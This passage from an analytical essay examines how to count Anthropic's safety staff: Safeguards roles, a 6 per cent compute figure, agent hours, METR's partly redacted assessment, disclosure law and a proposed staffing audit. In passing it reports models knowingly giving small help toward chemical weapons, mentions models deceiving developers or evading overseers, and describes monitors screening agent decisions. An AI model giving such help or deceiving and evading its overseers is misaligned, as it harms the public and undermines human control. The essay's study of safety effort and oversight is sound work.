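Anthropic takes the same view in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public statement of its safety goals. It names security, safeguards, alignment and policy as areas where it must improve quickly. It defines safeguards as preventing dangerous use of its models, including use inside Anthropic.

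Anthropic's releases also depend on Safeguards' work. Anthropic activated a level of protection called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 under its responsible scaling policy. Orr wrote that Safeguards therefore had to do "a great job of protecting the world" in case Claude could give real help to someone seeking dangerous capabilities. The clearest example is the November 2026 pause on general releases. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pause would last until the misuse classifiers improved.

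Safeguards and alignment also overlap. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were too susceptible to harmful misuse when operating a computer. They sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A classifier might have blocked that help, but the models' tendency to give it is an alignment problem, so staff from either team could have worked on preventing it.

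A reader who replied to Orr's post thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might carry over to misaligned models. A system for detecting users who try to get dangerous instructions could have much in common with one for detecting models that try to evade their overseers. The reader thought the benefit to alignment might be comparable to that of working on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who deliberately aimed for it. But the reader would still advise most people who worry about misalignment to join the alignment team.

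### Why they might not

Large online services employed people to do much of this work long before chatbots existed. Jacob Klein, who leads Threat Intelligence at Anthropic, previously built the trust and safety organization at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and before that worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. This background is an excellent qualification for the job, and it also shows how similar the job is to work at companies not usually described as AI safety organizations.

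The number of staff who review conversations also tends to grow with the number of users. Suppose users have 10 million conversations a day, classifiers flag one in 10,000 for human review, and each review takes ten minutes. All of these numbers are hypothetical. If an analyst spends six hours a day on reviews, the company needs

10,000,000 / 10,000 × 10 / 360 ≈ 28 analysts

With twice as many conversations, it needs 56 analysts, even if the model is no more dangerous. If better classifiers halved the number of flags without missing more abuse, 28 analysts would again be enough. Anthropic presumably hopes for something similar, since it asks its nuclear analysts to help automate enforcement.

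The more basic objection is that stopping today's users from misusing Claude doesn't show whether a future model can be trusted. Even closing every criminal's account would not protect against a model that deceives its developers. Orr wrote that Safeguards focuses on present and near-future harms, while many people who ask about the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

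Another reader argued under Orr's post that preventing misuse at Anthropic reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment does. The reader considered misuse a smaller danger than misalignment and closer to being solved. In the reader's view, controls on Anthropic's own service also don't stop criminals from using stolen models or ones with freely downloadable weights, which the reader put some 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The reader added that better enforcement at Anthropic does little to prevent misuse of other companies' models, whereas an alignment method could help several developers.

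Orr agreed that alignment was very important, but said that Anthropic's precautions do influence competitors and that Anthropic's actions had affected Orr's own work at Google DeepMind. One person's experience is limited evidence, though Orr was in a good position to know. Orr also said Anthropic planned to keep publishing the research behind its safeguards.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls Anthropic's promise about nuclear weapons "security theater" in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. Khlaaf argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, a classifier that stops it from revealing them is useless. This is a serious point about nuclear weapons, because much of the important information is secret. It applies less well to biology, where a lot of dangerous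 knowledge is in published papers. But the objection is about whether the work succeeds, while a safety share measures effort and includes alignment researchers whose ideas fail.

Releases depend on Safeguards, but this is also a weaker reason to count the team than it seemed. If Anthropic can't sell a new model until the classifiers work, improving them brings in revenue, so a company that cared only about money would hire people to do it too.

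### Two tests for a role

Since Safeguards contains such different jobs, it makes more sense to classify them one at a time. Two questions help:

1. Would the role exist at an ordinary software company, meaning one that doesn't develop frontier AI?
2. If the company had twice as many customers but the same model, would it need more people in the role? Or would it need more if the model became more capable and the number of customers stayed the same?

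The first question identifies work specific to advanced AI. The second separates the cost of running a popular service from the cost of dealing with a more dangerous technology.

| Role | At an ordinary software company? | Grows mainly with | Count as safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analyst | yes | customers | usually no |
| Bioweapons-classifier engineer | no | capability | yes |
| Security engineer | yes | customers or capability, depending on the task | the time spent protecting model weights |
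| Policy lobbyist | yes | neither directly | the time spent on laws about AI risk |
| Designer of Claude's character | no | capability | yes |

The job title "fraud analyst" doesn't settle whether someone should be counted, because it covers two kinds of work. Some fraud analysts block fake accounts and stolen credit cards, as they would at an online shop, and that work grows with the number of customers, however capable the model is. Others stop people from using Claude to run scams. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) includes a financial fraud role among the July openings. The need for that work depends partly on the model's capability, because a model that can hold a convincing conversation for weeks is more useful to a swindler than one that can only write a bad email.

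**A bioweapons-classifier engineer** is the easiest to include in a count of safety staff. Ordinary software companies don't need one, and neither did AI developers when their models knew too little biology to help anyone make a bioweapon. Checking more customers' conversations mostly takes more computing power, and the same few engineers can maintain the classifier whether it checks a million conversations or a billion.

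A security engineer may protect customer data, model weights or both. Protecting the weights, unlike protecting customer data, becomes more important as the model becomes more capable, because a stolen model would be more dangerous. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party software components with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. An engineer who spends half the week on that work and half on customer logins should count as 0.5 of a safety employee.

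**Policy lobbyists** show the limits of the second question. How many a company employs probably depends on how many laws politicians are considering and how much money is at stake, but what they argue for matters more. Anthropic defines its policy area as developing and advocating a way for policymakers to manage AI risks across the industry. Someone who spends the day on that belongs in a broad count, while a lobbyist with the same job title who tried to weaken safety rules would not.

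**A designer of Claude's character** has no close equivalent at an ordinary company. The work matters more as Claude acts more independently, because its values then guide more decisions that nobody checks. Anthropic also defines alignment partly as making models behave consistently with their constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended values, so writing that document seems to count as alignment work by the company's own definition. Carlsmith, who joined to help with it, had written long reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers. That background makes the safety purpose more believable, but the job would pass both tests without it.

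The nuclear analyst from the July notice is a mixed case. Most ordinary companies wouldn't employ one, and Anthropic needs the expertise only if Claude might know enough to be dangerous. But the number of analysts may grow with the number of conversations they have to read. Hiring the first analyst for each kind of weapon therefore looks like a response to what Claude can do, though by the twentieth it looks more like a response to how many people use it.

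These tests identify work that exists because of advanced AI, but they don't measure how valuable work is. Staff who detect child abuse images would fail both tests, because any large platform needs them and needs more of them as it grows. Yet they may prevent more suffering this year than many alignment researchers. Leaving them out only keeps the safety share focused on the question people usually have in mind.

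### How much the choice changes the share

Suppose a company has 200 alignment and interpretability researchers, 250 safeguards staff, and 250 people in security, policy and societal impacts. It has 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them technical. These numbers are hypothetical, and the last column assumes that everyone counted is technical.

| Hypothetical company: who counts | People | Out of all staff (5,000) | Out of technical staff (2,000) |
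|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 200 | 4% | 10% |
| The same, plus safeguards | 450 | 9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus security, policy and societal impacts | 700 | 14% | 35% |

The largest figure is almost nine times the smallest. Adding the safeguards staff more than doubles the share in both columns, so for this company, whether to count them affects the share more than any likely error in counting the researchers.

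The assumption in the last column is generous, because many enforcement analysts and nearly all lobbyists are not technical staff. If only 100 of the safeguards staff and 120 of the last group were technical, the figures in that column would be 10, 15 and 21 per cent.

Applying the two tests to each job would give a figure in between. If 100 of the safeguards staff and 100 of the others passed, the company would have 400 safety staff, or 8 per cent of all employees. This would require examining 500 jobs, which outsiders are unlikely to be able to do.

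Counting safeguards staff also means that the safety share can rise because the company has more customers. Suppose the number of customers doubles, Safeguards grows from 250 to 500 people to keep up, and the company hires nobody else. The share that includes safeguards rises from 9 to 13.3 per cent (700 / 5,250), while the share for alignment and interpretability falls from 4 to 3.8 per cent (200 / 5,250). The company could announce a large increase in safety staffing in a year when it hired no alignment researchers.

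### When counting them misleads

A figure that includes Safeguards is accurate as long as people understand what it covers. A company with 450 people working on alignment, interpretability and the prevention of misuse can truthfully say that 9 per cent of its staff work on safety. But anyone who thinks all 450 are researching how to keep advanced AI under control is overestimating, because fewer than half of them are.

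Journalists often make it easy to mistake safeguards for all of Anthropic's safety work. Palazzolo's *Anthropic's New Safety Lead; The Startup Making Nvidia's Software Easier To Use* introduces Orr as the new head of safeguards, but someone who read only the headline might think Orr was in charge of all safety work at the company. Deutscher's reference to a single "safety team" similarly made it unclear which safety staff the November 2026 transfers involved.

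The broad label "safety researcher" is sometimes accurate for safeguards staff. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) is about Mrinank Sharma, who had led Safeguards Research. He did safety research, so a rule excluding everyone with "safeguards" in their team's name would also have been wrong.

Anthropic's own statements are mostly careful enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) contains the one that sounds most like a claim about the share, that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Amodei lists studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public about them, and adds advocacy for regulation, so the claim covers more than research. "Efforts" could also include money or computing power as well as people.

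The figure of "hundreds" dedicated to safety is more likely to mislead. The context in the Axios article suggests that it includes misuse analysts, but readers who see it quoted alone, next to Anthropic's description of itself as "an AI safety and research company", could easily take it to mean hundreds of researchers. No known statement from Anthropic claims that it has hundreds of safety researchers. The company could have prevented the confusion by telling Axios how many of the hundreds work in Safeguards.

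## Can compute figures, inspections or filings verify the share?

Anthropic is not known to have stated what percentage of its staff work on safety, but in September 2026 it published a percentage for its computing power (compute). Safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development (R&D) compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the closest thing to an official safety share, though it measures chip use rather than staff.

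### What the 6 per cent covers

The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company proposed tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That seems right, since there is no log of what engineers think about, but chips sit in known buildings and can log every job they run.

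The total covers only compute for AI R&D, so it presumably excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. It may also exclude the compute used to run the classifiers that check those conversations for misuse, in which case the 6 per cent leaves out one of the largest uses of compute in Safeguards.

EconoTimes doesn't report how Anthropic decided which jobs were safety work, and that choice could change the figure a lot. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes audited compute reports, classes a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Under that rule, RLHF would count as capabilities work, though Anthropic has said that developing it was safety research.

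Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting work as capabilities, because companies might otherwise relabel it. They point out that the simplest rule would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That would put the safety share at zero, just as saying "everyone works on safety" puts it at 100 per cent.

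Dean and Larsen's example of a compute report also shows that the share depends on what is counted and which total it is divided by. Their imaginary company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4 per cent for other R&D and 4 per cent for safeguards classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The "other R&D" is 4 per cent of all compute but 5.9 per cent (4 / 68) of R&D compute. Adding the classifiers brings it to 8 per cent of all compute.

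EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12 per cent of R&D compute in the same week in July. Adding the two figures could count some work twice, because the first classifies work by its purpose and the second by who did it. For example, a Claude agent running a safety experiment could appear in both.

A single week is also a short period to measure. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of R&D compute a week, 60 of them for safety and 500 for pretraining a new model. If it postpones the pretraining and leaves those chips idle, safety's share rises from 6 to 12 per cent even though the company does no more safety work. Anthropic's delay from November to January could have a similar effect, unless other capability research uses the chips.

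### From compute to people

Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share doesn't directly represent its whole safety effort. The caution appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September measurements. For example, an interpretability researcher can spend weeks studying an existing model, while a pretraining team may use thousands of chips for months.

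Let s be the safety share of R&D staff, and let k be the compute a safety researcher uses compared with other R&D staff. The safety share of compute, c, is then

c = sk / (sk + 1 − s)

A hypothetical company has 1,000 R&D staff, 200 of them in safety. Each safety researcher uses 1 unit of compute a week and everyone else uses 4, so k is a quarter. Safety work uses 200 of the 3,400 units (200 + 800 × 4), or 5.9 per cent. An outsider who took that as the safety share of staff would be well below the true figure of 20 per cent.

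Outsiders instead know c and want to find s. The next table keeps c at 6 per cent and varies k, which Anthropic doesn't appear to have published.

| Hypothetical compute per safety researcher | Safety share of R&D staff |
|---|---|
| Twice that of other R&D staff | 3.1% |
| The same | 6.0% |
| Half | 11.3% |
| A quarter | 20.3% |
| A tenth | 39.0% |

If safety researchers use less compute per person than their colleagues, as Anthropic's caution suggests, they make up more than 6 per cent of R&D staff. That is a useful minimum, provided the company would classify people and compute jobs by the same definition of safety. It isn't a minimum for the share of *all* staff, which includes salespeople and accountants.

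### When agents do most of the hours

AI agents now use some of the compute to do work that employees used to do. In Wilmers and colleagues' October 2026 study, there were six agent hours for every employee hour, counting only interactive agents, the kind an employee directs. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn notes that fully autonomous agents would add to that figure. In the research organization alone, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers.

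These ratios may exaggerate how much the agents do. PyTorchKR reports that interactive sessions spent about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person's input. If the agent hours include that waiting, 19 to 1 falls to about 4 to 1, and 6 to 1 to just over 1 to 1. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80 per cent as a share of session delays, which is a much weaker claim.

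Anthropic also sells these agents, so it benefits from making them look productive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, before the company's expected stock market listing.

Even at 4 to 1, a headcount misses most of the hours. Suppose a research group has 500 people, 100 of them in safety, and its agents work 19 hours per employee hour overall. The safety researchers run 5 hours of agent work for each hour of their own, and the other 400 people run 22.5. For every hour the whole group works, people and agents together work 10,000 hours, and safety accounts for 100 × 6 = 600 of them. Safety therefore has 20 per cent of the people but 6 per cent of the hours. If the agents were distributed differently, safety could have well over 20 per cent of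 the hours.

Safety research can use AI agents, whose work doesn't show up in a headcount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, or 20 forty-hour weeks, using about $18,000 of compute. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people still chose the problem and designed the scoring.

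Headcount is an even poorer measure of how Anthropic oversees its own agents. 凤凰网 reports that one monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human reviewer. A few people could review 50 transcripts, but the size of the review team wouldn't show whether 50 is enough.

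Headcount still measures how much human attention goes to safety, which matters while attention is the bottleneck and people choose which problems to work on. But it has become a poor measure of how much safety work gets done, and a company that published it in 2026 without the matching compute figure would leave out a lot.

### What METR could and couldn't check

An outsider with access to Anthropic's internal records could settle most of this quickly. METR had that kind of access in the autumn of 2026, but used it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

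The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

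METR saw headcount data, but as evidence about speed. It didn't set out to measure the share of staff who work on safety, and its published conclusions don't include that figure.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This was the check that mattered most for the safety share, and it would have tested something very like the 6 per cent figure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, the company under inspection, dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The midpoint of the 11 weeks was around September 20, three days after Anthropic published the 6 per cent figure. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the change, and the explanation may be mundane, such as records that would have taken too long to sort.

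Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions.

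Anthropic's reason is a fair one for withholding details of its algorithms. It would be much weaker for withholding a staffing percentage, because knowing that 9 per cent of Anthropic works on safety would hardly help a rival train a better model. Exact team sizes are more sensitive, since they show which research the company is prioritising.

The findings METR could publish show why inside access is useful. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff read a private version of the report. Anthropic had released a public version in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly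 be higher. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence left readers with a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported, though it wasn't false. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. A statement that "hundreds" of people are dedicated to safety could have the same weakness.

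### Embedded evaluators

Amodei has promised embedded evaluators, who would make this kind of access permanent. In September Anthropic promised to draw them from several independent organizations and to give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

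The evaluators' job is to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of models and the processes that train them. This doesn't explicitly include staffing, but they might still check it. Anthropic says the evaluators will monitor key metrics such as those it published in September, which include the division of compute, and a staffing share could naturally be added to these. If Amodei's announcement that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety-related work counts as a commitment, checking it is also part of the evaluators' job as written.

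Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Claude.

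Friendships seem less of a worry for a staff count than for a judgement about whether a model is safe, because a second reviewer can repeat the count and should get nearly the same answer. The bigger problem is that the company can revoke a reviewer's authority, which a bank can't do to its supervisor halfway through an examination. The dropped compute check is an example of this problem.

### What the stock market listing adds

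As a company with publicly traded shares, Anthropic also has legal duties to investors. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the S-1 misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

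The law punishes false and misleading statements, which is why the filing's total of about 5,300 employees is a good denominator. But omitting something no rule requires is usually neither false nor misleading. Vague statements are also fairly safe, because US courts often treat a claim that safety is a company's highest priority as "puffery", too general for an investor to rely on. A specific claim would be riskier. If a filing said that 500 employees worked on AI safety research and most of them turned out to be fraud analysts, shareholders could at least argue that it was misleading.

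Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission has also required companies to describe their "human capital" in annual reports and registration statements, to the extent it is material to understanding the business. The description includes the number of employees and any staffing measures or objectives the company focuses on in running the business, such as those for hiring, developing and keeping staff. The commission deliberately didn't define human capital or prescribe a list of figures.

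Anthropic would therefore have to report a safety headcount only if its managers both used one to run the company and the figure was material. Managers who move more than 100 people into safety-related work presumably track how many people do it, and the figure could be material because Anthropic's reputation for safety is part of what it sells. But most investors probably care more about revenue, and the company makes the first judgement about what is material. Its lawyers could reasonably decide that the total headcount and a few paragraphs about recruitment were enough.

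Annual reports will still help, because they should give outsiders a dated total every year. Suing over an annual report is harder than suing over an S-1, because investors usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Delaware law requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their stated benefit. The report must include factual information based on standards that the board chooses. Anthropic's board could choose the share of staff who work on safety as one of those standards, but it doesn't have to.

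### A workable audit

Proposals for auditing compute offer a good model for auditing staff. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that auditors need to verify that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that no compute is hidden elsewhere. The same two checks apply to staff, and the second is easier because paying employees leaves payroll records.

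The audit would start with a list of everyone Anthropic employed on one date, say December 31, 2026. The reviewer would compare it with the payroll and the total in the annual report. Contractors, fellows and residents would go on a separate list. Otherwise the company could raise its safety share by moving capability engineers to an outside contractor, which would reduce the employee count without changing anyone's work.

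Anthropic would also have to publish its role definitions before anyone started counting. It needs one definition for the narrow count and one for the broad count, and it must say how to classify unclear cases such as fine-tuning engineers and fraud analysts. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count a role as not safety if it could go either way, and that rule would work well here. The result might be a little too low, but the company would gain nothing by inventing a safety purpose for ordinary jobs. The definitions would also help readers interpret Anthropic's undated statement that "hundreds of people" there work to safeguard against AI's risks.

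Each person's share of time would then be recorded in full-time equivalents and averaged over a quarter, so that a loan of staff between two training runs doesn't look permanent. Relying on people's own accounts of how they spend their time is risky. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted from its own research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

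Project records would be a useful check on what people say, and Anthropic has already done some of the sorting. 凤凰网 reports that the company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents for its September measurements, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Someone could mark each of the most detailed categories as safety or not, and check whether the result roughly matched the time shares for the same teams.

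The outside reviewer could check a sample of staff instead of interviewing everyone. Suppose a company lists 500 of its 5,000 staff as working full time on safety. The reviewer picks 100 of them at random, plus 200 of the rest, and looks at what each one did.

| Hypothetical audit | Staff | Sampled | Found to work on safety | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as safety | 500 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
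| Listed as other | 4,500 | 200 | 2 | 45 |
| Whole company | 5,000 | 300 | – | 495 |

The estimated share is 495 / 5,000 = 9.9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The company's claim of 10 per cent holds up because two errors in its safety list roughly cancel: about 50 people on the list don't belong there, and a similar number were missing from it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second row, so a reviewer with time for another 100 interviews should choose people the company didn't list.

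Three hundred half-hour interviews would take one person about four weeks. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks working at Anthropic, so the audit is well within what an outside group has already done there. The reviewer would see names and job descriptions, but the public would need only the totals, definitions and error rates.

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish compute figures where misreporting is punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires of large AI developers, and moving to financial filings as soon as possible. They expect a chief executive and board who might be liable would check the numbers much more carefully before releasing them. Liability would probably have the same effect on staff numbers.

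The agreement with the reviewer would need terms that METR didn't have in the autumn. Anthropic could redact names and the details of secret projects, but not the totals or the reviewer's opinion of them. The company also shouldn't be able to drop part of the audit once it had begun.
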